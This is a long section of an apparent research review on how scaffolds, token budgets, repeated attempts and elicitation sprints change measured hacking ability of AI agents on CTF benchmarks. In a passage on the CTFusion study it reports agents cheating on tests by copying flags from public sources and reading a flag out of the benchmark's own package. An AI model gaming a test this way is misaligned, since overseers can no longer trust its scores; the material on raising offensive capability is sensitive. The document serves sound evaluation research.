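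Much of the work was removing obstacles in the InterCode scaffold, which showed the agent its last five commands and cut each output to 500 characters. Agents also often found a flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Turtayev and colleagues kept the whole history, raised the output limit to 3,500 characters and allowed more turns. They preinstalled the programs the model had tried to use. They also used a GPT-4o feature that forces output into a fixed structure, which reduced malformed commands.

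The researchers considered ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes down a thought before each command, the most important change. They then added a planning step before the twelfth turn, which produced ReAct&Plan. A more elaborate method, Tree of Thoughts, tries five possible commands at a time and continues from the two most promising, but it did no better.

Petrov and Volkov's 2025 paper, which is mainly about competitions that Palisade ran later, wrongly attributes the original 40% to GPT-4o. The 2024 paper attributes it to GPT-4, which must be right, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024, the year after InterCode appeared. The mistake makes a comparison between two models look like a re-test of one. It also understates GPT-4o's improvement, because that model initially solved 26 of the 85 tasks.

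### What the ablations can and cannot show

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the rest performs. Turtayev and colleagues started from the version that solved 81 tasks and changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
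| No planning step | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini does the work instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Apart from structured output, no part of the scaffold appears to matter much. The five changes to the scaffold rather than the model reduced the number of tasks solved by 21 in total, yet the new scaffold as a whole helped GPT-4o solve at least 36 more. Some of this gap arises because Palisade did not test removing ReAct itself or going back to the short memory.

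The parts can also substitute for one another. If an agent can solve a task either with a ready-made program or by writing its own script over several turns, it will still solve the task after losing either the program or the extra turns. Ablating each part separately therefore makes both look useless, although the agent would fail without either one.

Repeated attempts hide losses too. Take a task that the agent solves 80% of the time, and suppose that removing some part lowers this to 50%. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is

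$$1-0.2^5 \approx 99.97\%$$

before the change and

$$1-0.5^5 \approx 96.9\%$$

after it. A loss of 30 points on each attempt shows up as a loss of 3. With 81 of 85 tasks solved, many tasks are probably in this position, and the ablations would have shown much bigger differences on a single attempt or on harder tasks.

Odds partly correct for the ceiling effect. Without structured output, the odds of success fall from about 20 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a factor of more than three, although the score falls by only nine percentage points. Using odds does not solve the opposite problem, that differences of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance.

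### Whether the models remembered the answers

PicoCTF exercises and many people's solutions to them are public. A model that had seen the solutions in training could submit the right flag without hacking. Turtayev and colleagues began to suspect this had happened because their results were much better than earlier ones, and because an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks when it got stuck.

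Palisade therefore asked an agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, which Palisade interpreted as a sign that the tasks were straightforward. Palisade could not confirm that the whole set was in the training data, but thought part of it probably was.

Nine tasks are too few to explain the improvement. Without them, GPT-4o with ReAct&Plan still solved at least 70 of the remaining 76 tasks (92%). With the InterCode scaffold and ten attempts, it solved between 34 and 43 of them (at most 57%). Memory should also have helped GPT-4o under both scaffolds, so it probably inflates both scores more than the difference between them.

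That reasoning has limits, because more turns and attempts give a model more chances to submit a flag it remembers. Asking for flags directly also can't show whether a model remembers the method from a published solution but not the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) looks for such cases in the record of each run. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on 240 challenges from four sets, among them InterCode-CTF and Cybench, and had two models from different developers judge the records.

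### Crossing models with scaffolds

Scores on public hacking tests rise over the years because both models and scaffolds improve. To divide the progress between them, a researcher needs four scores: an old and a new model, each with an old and a new scaffold, on the same tasks with the same number of attempts. Write *S* with two subscripts, the first for the model and the second for the scaffold, and use 0 for old and 1 for new. The total progress is

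$$S_{11}-S_{00}$$

The scaffold's effect can be measured on either model, and the model's effect with either scaffold. Averaging the two measurements gives

$$E_{\text{scaffold}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{01}-S_{00})+(S_{11}-S_{10})\right]$$

$$E_{\text{model}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{10}-S_{00})+(S_{11}-S_{01})\right]$$

and these two add up to the total. A further quantity, the interaction, shows how much of the progress appears only when the new model and the new scaffold come together:

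$$I=S_{11}-S_{10}-S_{01}+S_{00}$$

Google's buffer overflow results happen to contain all four scores, here with 20 attempts:

| Model | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The formulas attribute 0.41 of the 0.81 improvement to the scaffold and 0.40 to the model, but 0.78 of it comes from the interaction between the two. Neither change did much without the other, so the even split is just a convention for dividing the interaction and doesn't describe two separate causes. Someone who had tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo would have concluded that scaffolds hardly matter, and someone who had used only Meta's prompt would have concluded that GPT-4 Turbo was no better than the older model.

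Each model's own elicitation gap is more useful than the averages for judging underestimation. The gap is 0.02 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.80 for GPT-4 Turbo, on the same tasks with the same pair of scaffolds. Palisade's results don't allow this comparison because they include no run of GPT-4 with ReAct&Plan.

The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model in tests outside hacking. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. The size of the effect differed significantly between models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which uses a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, concludes that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated, because the scaffold limits which approaches a model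 can take and the model determines how well it carries them out. On that test, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved each task with at least one of the scaffolds, so choosing the best scaffold for each task would have given both models 100%. That figure overstates their performance, because choosing scaffolds after seeing the results also counts lucky successes.

### Later re-tests on cyber tasks

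NYU CTF Bench, which has 200 tasks from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, offers a longer series of results for one older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EnIGMA's published score with that model was 13.5%. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) got 19% with a scaffold in which one agent explores the task and writes a prompt, a second makes a plan, and others carry out its steps. *CRAKEN* (2025) added a searchable database of security knowledge and reached 21%. On Cybench's 40 tasks, the difference between EnIGMA and D-CIPHER was smaller, at 20% against 22.5%, or one task.

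These figures suggest an elicitation gap of at least 7.5 points in the EnIGMA score, far smaller than the gaps in the two founding cases. But Udeshi and colleagues took EnIGMA's numbers from its publication rather than rerunning it, so any difference in attempts, budget or the state of the tasks would look like an effect of the scaffold. Some of the gains in individual categories also rest on very few tasks. CRAKEN's improvement on web challenges from 5.3% to 15.8%, for example, is consistent with solving three of 19 tasks instead of one.

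Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, did run both scaffolds themselves. They tested three models on 180 of the NYU tasks and allowed three attempts at each:

| Model | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.4% | 14.4% |

The older scaffold scored higher with every model, which reverses the ranking that D-CIPHER's developers had published. If we treat Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the old model and GPT-4.1 as the new one, the formulas attribute a gain of about 5.6 points to the newer model and a loss of 3.3 points to the newer scaffold. This split is rough because the two models come from different companies and the scaffolds' results differ by only three to nine tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with D-CIPHER scored 10.6% with three attempts in one laboratory and 19% in another. Until someone explains that discrepancy,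 a scaffold's advantage over a score taken from another group's publication is weak evidence of an elicitation gap.

Lee and colleagues also show how a better tool can produce a false gain. They gave D-CIPHER a web search, which human competitors use routinely, and its average score rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The run logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63, the agent copied a flag from a public source, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. An attacker facing a new target would find no such answers, so at least part of the 11.5-point gain would not help in a real attack.

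Even without a web search, models may score higher because they remember tasks from training. When Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER to rely only on its own reasoning and not on what it knew about the task from training, its combined success rate with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They attribute the drop to contamination, although the instruction could also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge. Across both scaffolds and all three models, the average success rate was 14.4% on the NYU tasks and 6.3% in five live competitions with previously unpublished challenges, but the live challenges may just have been harder.

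Contamination distorts the crossed design because a newer model has had more opportunity to train on solutions to old tasks. Some of what the formulas attribute to the model may therefore be memory. Fresh tasks solve that problem, but researchers then have to run the old model again, and its developer may have withdrawn it. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their contamination test for that reason. An old model may also be unable to operate a new scaffold. Project Zero tried to include Mistral's models but gave up because it couldn't get the multi-step set-up to work reliably with them.

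Some newer cyber tests include a comparison of scaffolds. *ExploitBench* (2026) runs a model in three ways: with a minimal scaffold that is the same for every model, with that scaffold plus automatic nudges such as a request to continue when the model stops early, and with the model developer's own command-line tool. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) runs several models with four scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, on 615 tasks.

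*ExploitBench* and *CyberGym-E2E* define an equal budget differently. *ExploitBench* limits the number of turns, but some of the models it tested write about three times as much per turn as others. *CyberGym-E2E* allows $10 and 90 minutes per task. Because $10 buys fewer tokens from an expensive model, it also reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 without the cap. A researcher who compares an old model with a new one will also have to choose whether to hold turns, tokens or money constant. Part of the measured progress will depend on that choice, because prices and output per turn change between generations.

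## Effort sweeps and where the curve flattens

Palisade's re-test of GPT-4o compared a low-effort score with a high-effort one. It showed that the low-effort score was too low, but not whether the high-effort score was too low as well. Testers can help answer that with an effort sweep, in which they run the same model on the same tasks at many levels of effort and plot the score against effort. If the score stops rising, more effort of the same kind would probably not have helped much. If it is still rising at the highest level, the elicitation gap is larger than the testers measured, and they have to raise the effort limit or extrapolate.

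### How a sweep works

Testers vary one kind of effort, such as the number of tokens, turns or attempts, and keep the model, the tasks and the rest of the scaffold fixed. If they varied two kinds at once, they couldn't tell which one had raised the score. They increase the effort in multiples, usually of two or ten, because the first million tokens normally raise the score far more than the fiftieth million. The graph's horizontal axis is logarithmic too, so a straight line means that every doubling adds the same number of points.

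A sweep over tokens needs only one set of runs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let every run continue up to a high cap and note when it first succeeded. The score for a smaller budget *t* is then the share of runs that had succeeded by that point:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$$

Here *N* is the number of runs, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the final score of run *i*, and κ<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens the run had used when it reached that score. The last factor is 1 if the run reached that score within *t* tokens and 0 otherwise. The low end of such a curve is only an approximation, because an agent told that its budget is small may work differently.

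To test for a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap, *B*, with the score at half the cap:

$$g=\frac{S(B)-S(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

*g* is the current rate of improvement, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as having levelled off when *g* is below 1.

### Runs of up to 50 million tokens

For a long time, large budgets did little for hacking agents. According to AISI, most models lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long runs, so extra tokens mainly raised the cost. To check whether this was still true, AISI and Irregular each tested models from November 2025 and earlier models on a selection of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also gave its agents a compaction tool, which condenses the earlier part of a run so the model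 can still use it, and Irregular did something similar.

Both generations gained from the larger budgets, and the newer models gained more. They could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times as large as testers typically set. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

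That 8% is a share of tasks, and a task counts even if the model solved it only once, late in the sweep. If a model solved each of those tasks in one run out of ten, they would add only 0.8 points to its average success rate. The figure is therefore not an elicitation gap in the usual sense, although a defender who wants to know what is possible at all may care more about the first success than the average.

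With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and a few hard ones approached $100. Almost any attacker could afford one such run. AISI points out that the expense for testers comes from repeating runs over many tasks, but at $10 each, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost only about $3,550 per model.

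AISI warns that the samples were too small to give precise success rates, so the plateaus could move with more data. It also can't separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain from the model's, although differences between models with the same type of scaffold suggest that the model matters. It is unclear whether the finding holds outside hacking, and AISI cites results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, as a hint that it may not hold for all software tasks.

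### Ten models and a simulated company network

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, analysed a larger set of AISI's runs. The set covers ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, on 71 CTF tasks. Each model had five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. By the test described above, all ten were still improving at the cap.

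That test is easy to pass, however. With 355 runs per model, one additional success in the second half of the budget gives a *g* of 0.94, and two give 1.9. A model therefore counted as still improving if just two of its runs first succeeded between 25 million and 50 million tokens. The result shows that none of the ten models had stopped improving altogether, but some may have improved very little.

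McFadyen and colleagues compared models using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree on every pair and −1 when they are exact opposites. A model's release date had a correlation of 0.94 with its score at 50 million tokens, and also 0.94 with how steeply its score rose with budget once it had begun to solve tasks. Newer models thus gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. AISI and Irregular had found the same, but the two studies are not independent because both draw on AISI's runs.

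They also estimated how the newest model differed from the oldest on a task of average difficulty. The newest was 49 percentage points more likely to solve the task in at least two of five runs. On tasks that a model could solve, the newest model's success rate across runs was 22 points higher, and it used only about a quarter as many output tokens. A fixed budget should therefore have little effect on a new model's results on tasks that older models could already do. The ability that a fixed budget hides is more likely to be on harder tasks that models have only recently become able to solve.

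McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed results from "The Last Ones", a 32-step range in which the agent tries to steal data from a protected internal database. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (2026), by Folkerts and co-authors at AISI and Irregular, describes the range. McFadyen and colleagues report that Folkerts et al. used budgets of 10 million to 100 million tokens, five to ten runs and a standard scaffold with security tools, at up to about $80 a run.

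The reanalysis covers five models with five runs each. GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, but that Mythos Preview's plateau may be partly a ceiling effect, because it had already completed most of the range.

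There are so few runs that if one run completes one more step between 50 million and 100 million tokens, *g* is 2.1. Both plateaus therefore mean that no run made progress in the second half of its budget, and each of the three rising curves could come from a single step.

The same study tested six models on five sets of tasks from other fields, with larger budgets than testers normally allow. The first three columns of numbers below are the study's own figures, averaged over the models. The last column divides the gain by the number of times the budget doubled, because the study extended some budgets much further than others.

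| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
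| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. On TerminalBench, the budget rose by little more than a third, which makes the headroom look small. But scores rose nearly as much per doubling as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. A budget that is generous for one set of tasks can be far too small for another, so testers can't assume that a plateau found on other tasks applies to hacking.

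### Five ways to spend the same small budget

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested five kinds of effort on one model. They varied the number of attempts and the number of turns per attempt. They also had the model revise its prompt after each failure, redesign the sequence of steps in its scaffold, and fine-tune itself on its successful runs. The model got no help from people or stronger models.

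Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model with public weights, on tasks from InterCode-CTF. They used 54 tasks to develop improvements to the agent and another 36 for testing. The baseline agent had 20 turns and one attempt, and scored 0.58 on average. They then allowed eight hours of computing on an H100, a chip for running AI models, at a cost of less than $36. The best method improved on the baseline by more than 40%.

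This is a relative gain, from 0.58 to more than 0.81. It also compares one attempt with many. The published counts of unsolved tasks show how much of the gain comes from repetition alone:

| Attempts | Unsolved with plain repetition, of 36 | Unsolved with prompt revision, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Ten plain attempts raise the score from 58% to 81%, a relative gain of 39%, so repetition accounts for almost all of the improvement over those attempts. Wei and colleagues consider prompt revision the most dangerous of the five methods because it searches more efficiently. In their counts, though, it never gets even one task ahead of plain repetition. (The difference in the first row is chance, since neither agent has revised anything yet.)

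Whether an attacker can get this gain depends on the target. Attackers who have a copy of a program on their own computer can restart it and try again as often as they like. Wei and colleagues call such targets non-stateful. A stateful target, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords, keeps a record of what has happened, so the attacker may get only one attempt.

Only improvements to a single attempt help against a stateful target, and these were much smaller. Adding turns stopped improving results at 40 turns, or about 2.5 hours of computing. Two rounds of redesigning the agent's steps cut unsolved tasks from 16.2 to 13.2, raising the score from 55% to 63%, a relative gain of 15%. A headline of "more than 40%" would badly overstate the elicitation gap for an intruder who has only one attempt.

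To benefit from repeated attempts, an attacker must also be able to recognise a success. In a CTF, the flag is a clear signal, and Wei and colleagues argue that many real attacks give an equally clear one, such as access to a system that was closed before. Without such a signal, the benefit can almost disappear. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. But when an automatic method had to pick one answer, the success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

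### Why a plateau depends on the scaffold

Wei and colleagues also raised the turn limit on harder tasks. On the 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench, going from 10 turns to 30 increased the average number of solved tasks from 5.1 to 6.8. On Cybench's 40 tasks it went from 2.0 to 2.5. One might conclude that the model had reached its limit. But the reasons for failure on the NYU tasks changed a good deal:

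| Reason for failure | 10 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Out of turns, with no other fault found | 131.2 | 72.5 |
| Output in a format the scaffold couldn't read | 14.3 | 60.5 |
| History too long for the model | 13.4 | 31.5 |

With more turns, far fewer runs failed because they ran out of time. Many failed instead because the scaffold couldn't cope with a long run. It had no way to shorten the history, and Wei and colleagues think the long history also made the model more likely to stray from the required format. AISI's compaction tool addresses this kind of problem. It might not have enabled Qwen to solve the tasks, but a sweep without such a tool can't show whether it would have. In another example from Wei and colleagues, the agent repeated nearly the same output from the fifth turn until it reached its 60-turn limit. More turns would not have rescued that run, but a scaffold that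 detects repetition might have.

Project Naptime is an even clearer case. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.5 on the buffer overflow tests with Meta's prompt, so anyone extending that curve would have expected it to level off at 0.5 or lower. With Naptime's tools, the model reached a perfect score.

A plateau can also depend on how the testers divide the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On TerminalBench, with a total of 10 million tokens, the single run succeeded 66% of the time, and at least one of the ten shorter runs succeeded 72% of the time. Splitting helped only when the total was at least 5 million to 10 million tokens, because below that each run was too short to make progress. The benefit was smaller for newer models. McFadyen and colleagues didn't make this comparison for cyber tasks, so it is unclear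 whether a hacking agent whose single-run curve has flattened would do better by starting again.

McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold, so they describe their results as a lower bound. The same applies to any single-scaffold sweep. A plateau shows that more of one type of effort no longer improves results with that scaffold. Testers need to repeat the sweep with a different scaffold before they can draw conclusions about the model itself.

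### Fitting a curve and extending it

When a curve has not levelled off, testers can fit a formula to it and estimate the score at a higher effort. AISI's finding of equal gains per doubling corresponds to the log-linear formula

$$S(B)=\alpha+\beta\log_2 B$$

where β is the number of points that each doubling of the budget *B* adds. For repeated attempts, Brown and colleagues proposed an exponentiated power law. In Wei and colleagues' notation it is

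$$R(k)=\exp(a\,k^{-b}),\qquad a<0,\; b>0$$

where *R*(*k*) is the average pass@k over the tasks. (Wei and colleagues print *b* < 0, which must be a slip, because the score would then fall as the attempts increased.) With one attempt the score is *e*<sup>a</sup>, so *a* sets the starting point. The other constant, *b*, sets how fast the score approaches 100%.

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks much faster than a power law as attempts increase. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slower improvement in the average across tasks to their mix of difficulties. The easy tasks are soon solved, and the remaining tasks are increasingly ones the model has only a tiny chance of solving on each attempt.

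Wei and colleagues' results for plain repetition can be used to test the power law. Their scores of 58.1% for one attempt and 80.6% for ten give *a* = −0.54 and *b* = 0.40. With these values, the power law predicts 75.2% for five attempts, and the actual figure was 75.4%. A log-linear curve through the same two points is also close, at 73.8%. But the two formulas diverge beyond the data. At 100 attempts, the power law predicts 92% and the log-linear curve predicts 103%, which is impossible.

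Token budgets raise the same problem. AISI's hypothetical model goes from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, which is 25 times the budget, or 4.64 doublings. Each doubling therefore adds

$$\frac{30-5}{\log_2 25}\approx 5.4\text{ points}$$

If the line stayed straight, the remaining 70 points would take another 13 doublings, and the model would reach 100% at

$$50\text{ million}\times 2^{13}\approx 410\text{ billion tokens}$$

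One such run would cost about $82,000 at $10 per 50 million tokens, and that rate is probably too low because AISI's average includes runs that ended early. The line also fails at small budgets, since it gives a score below zero for anything under about 1 million tokens.

Other curves pass through the same two points. The table below adds the exponentiated power law, with tokens in place of attempts, and a curve on which every doubling multiplies the odds of success by the same factor:

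| Token budget | Equal points per doubling | Exponentiated power law | Equal odds factor per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% | 37% | 40% |
| 500 million | 48% | 53% | 66% |
| 5 billion | 66% | 72% | 90% |
| 410 billion | 100% | 91% | 99% |

The estimates are within about 5 points of each other one doubling beyond the data, 18 points apart at ten times the tested budget, and 24 points apart at a hundred times. All three assume that the model keeps improving, but a curve that levels off at 31% would fit the two data points just as well. Extending a sweep by a doubling or two is therefore reasonable, but an estimate at a hundred times the tested budget mostly reflects the choice of formula.

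Performance does not always improve with more attempts. Brown and colleagues tested the eight Pythia models, which had little training on code, on a set of programming problems, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. They also found that some curves, including one for Llama 3 on formal mathematics, did not follow the power law closely.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem either. If testers make *n* attempts at each task, the numbers of tasks with no successes, one success, two, and so on determine the average pass@k for any *k* up to *n*. When *k* is larger than *n*, many different mixtures of hard and easy tasks generally produce the same counts but different scores, however many tasks the testers add.

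To see why, take a task that the model solves once in 200 attempts on average. In a test with 16 attempts, the model will fail every time with a probability of

$$0.995^{16}\approx 92\%$$

so the task looks much like an impossible one. With 1,000 attempts, the model will almost certainly solve it (99.3%). A score at 1,000 attempts therefore depends on how many of the apparently hopeless tasks are like this one, and 16 attempts reveal little about that.

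Singh and Singh measured the effect using Brown and colleagues' data, in which each task has 10,000 attempts. They used the results of only 16 attempts per task to calculate the highest and lowest failure rates possible at 1,000 attempts. In four cases from mathematics and programming, the highest was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. When failures are rare, even a large ratio may mean a difference of only a few points in the score. With 64 attempts, the range nearly vanished in one case because a single hard task accounted for all the remaining failures.

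They also give a simple bound. If a share *q* of tasks remains unsolved after *n* attempts, the share still unsolved after *k* attempts lies between

$$q^{k/n}\quad\text{and}\quad q$$

ignoring sampling error. For Wei and colleagues' 19.4% unsolved after ten attempts, this means that the score after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 81% to almost exactly 100%.

Forecasting can still be useful. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how best to use a limited number of attempts to predict the score at a much larger number, and checks its predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem. According to Singh and Singh, it allocates more attempts to the hard problems and assumes a particular mathematical form for the spread of difficulty. They agree that this can be useful but regard the form as an assumption that the data can't confirm. In one of their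 own tests, the same form understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

### When to stop raising the budget

Since a sweep could go on indefinitely, testers need a rule for ending it. Irregular proposes cost per success:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{total cost of all attempts}}{\text{number of successes}}$$

AISI and Irregular calculate the cost per success at a range of budgets. With a very small budget, few runs succeed, so each success is expensive. A larger budget brings more successes and the cost per success falls. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or face a problem the model can't solve. Both organisations found this dip on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests setting the budget at the lowest point of the dip, to get a good estimate of ability without overspending.

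The number of tokens per success can reach its minimum at a budget far too small to show what the model can achieve. In AISI's illustration, 100 runs with 2 million tokens each produce five successes, or 40 million tokens per success. With 50 million tokens each, there are 30 successes, but the 70 failed runs alone use 3.5 billion tokens, which brings the total to at least 117 million tokens per success, about three times as many. If the score rises by 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of the budget in between, tokens per success are lowest at a budget of about 2.9 million. The model scores roughly 8% there, so a tester who stopped at that point would miss most of the 30% it can reach.

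Cost per success is better suited to estimating how much an attacker would have to spend. It shows which budget per attempt is cheapest for someone who can retry freely and doesn't mind which targets they compromise. But an attacker who wants one particular, well-protected target can't substitute easier ones, and may have to pay for long runs. Cost also matters to defenders who run agents every day, and *Beyond Success Rate* argues that performance at a cost limit is more useful to them than peak performance.

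To estimate what a model can do, Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has. McFadyen and colleagues test for a plateau with a limit of 1 point per tenfold increase in effort, but the limit has to suit the size of the sample. One late success falls just below that limit with 355 runs but is worth 8.3 points with 40, so in the smaller sample chance decides whether the curve counts as flat. A small test set therefore needs more runs per task before anyone can claim a plateau.

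Readers can apply these checks only if testers publish their limits. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report results on the tests in their study, including developers' announcements, leaderboards and research papers. Of these, 42 did not report a token limit and 57 did not report a turn limit.

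## Elicitation sprints and open competitions

An elicitation sprint measures how far a team can raise a model's score in a fixed period, such as two weeks. Staff use that time to find problems, such as an agent losing track of its task on long runs, and write tools to fix them. An effort sweep doesn't measure the gains from this work because it only varies a setting that testers have already chosen, for example the token limit.

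### How a sprint estimates the gap

The team begins with a baseline, the model's score with the published set-up. It then divides the tasks into development tasks, which it may study, and test tasks, which it may not. For the rest of the period it reads the records of failed runs on the development tasks, changes a prompt or a tool and runs the agent again, logging the score and the hours worked each time. At the end it runs the original and the improved set-up on the test tasks, with the same model and budget. The estimated gap is

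$$\hat{G}=S_{\text{test}}(\text{final})-S_{\text{test}}(\text{baseline})$$

Suppose 80 hours of work raise the score from 20% to 50% on the development tasks, but only from 20% to 40% on the test tasks. The gap is then at least 20 points for an actor with similar skill and 80 hours available. The other 10 points came from luck or from changes that suited only the development tasks. If the logged development score was already 48% after 30 hours, an attacker could get most of the gain in under a week. If most of the gain came on the last day, the sprint probably ended too early.

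AISI's Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising these experiments across the institute. Researchers following the checklist behind AISI's structured protocol must establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. Choosing the analysis in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison later. Researchers must also fix obvious failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help. They record which ideas worked and which failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

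### Keeping the test tasks unseen

The most detailed advice on dividing the tasks is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on AISI's protocol. (The network brings together nine countries and the European Union. It wrote the guidance mainly for simpler tests than hacking agents, but considers much of it relevant to agents too.) It suggests starting with three separate sets:

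- two to five tasks for exploring by hand how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% of the tasks for the final score

The network considers reporting a score on the same tasks used for tuning to be among the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation.

These proportions cause trouble on small cyber test sets. With Cybench's 40 tasks, a team might explore with three, tune on 28 and keep nine for the final run. Each of the nine is worth 11 points. If the agent has a 50% chance on each, the standard deviation of its score on a single pass is

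$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{9}}\approx 17\text{ points}$$

so a real gain of 20 points could easily disappear in the noise. Repeated runs reduce the chance variation between runs, but nine tasks may still be unrepresentative. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. Wei and colleagues kept back 36 of their 90 InterCode tasks for testing, or 40%.

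### Deciding which failures to repair

A team that runs out of time will still have failures it could probably have fixed. To allow for them, METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) divide failures into three types. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. Examples are refusals, a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an agent that submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step will make fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens.

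METR allows testers to repair spurious failures even during the final run, or to count those runs as successes. Testers must leave real failures in the score if work on the development tasks has not removed them. The resulting score can be higher than any the agent achieved, because METR wants to estimate what moderate further effort would reach without making testers do all of that work. Because testers might excuse too many failures, METR reserves the label "spurious" for mistakes in the agent's behaviour that an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct, and that recur in the same direction.

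The guidelines allow a team to stop once it has dealt with all the spurious failures and has either addressed every major type of failure or addressed the five biggest causes and found that new ones keep appearing. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting, meaning that the changes suit the development tasks too closely. At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR recommends that another team later check this declaration by trying to improve them.

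METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Cyber sprints with published hours and gains are also hard to find, and AISI's account of its protocol gives no examples. AISI has described a two-week sprint in which its staff used several models to look for configuration errors in its own cloud systems. They found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, but did not measure how much their work improved a score. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a large rise on private challenges that models had almost never solved before. It attributes the rise to newer models and better scaffolding together, so the share due to elicitation is unknown. Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF comes closest to a cyber sprint. Petrov and Volkov say it took five weeks but do not give staff hours.

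### Palisade's first competition

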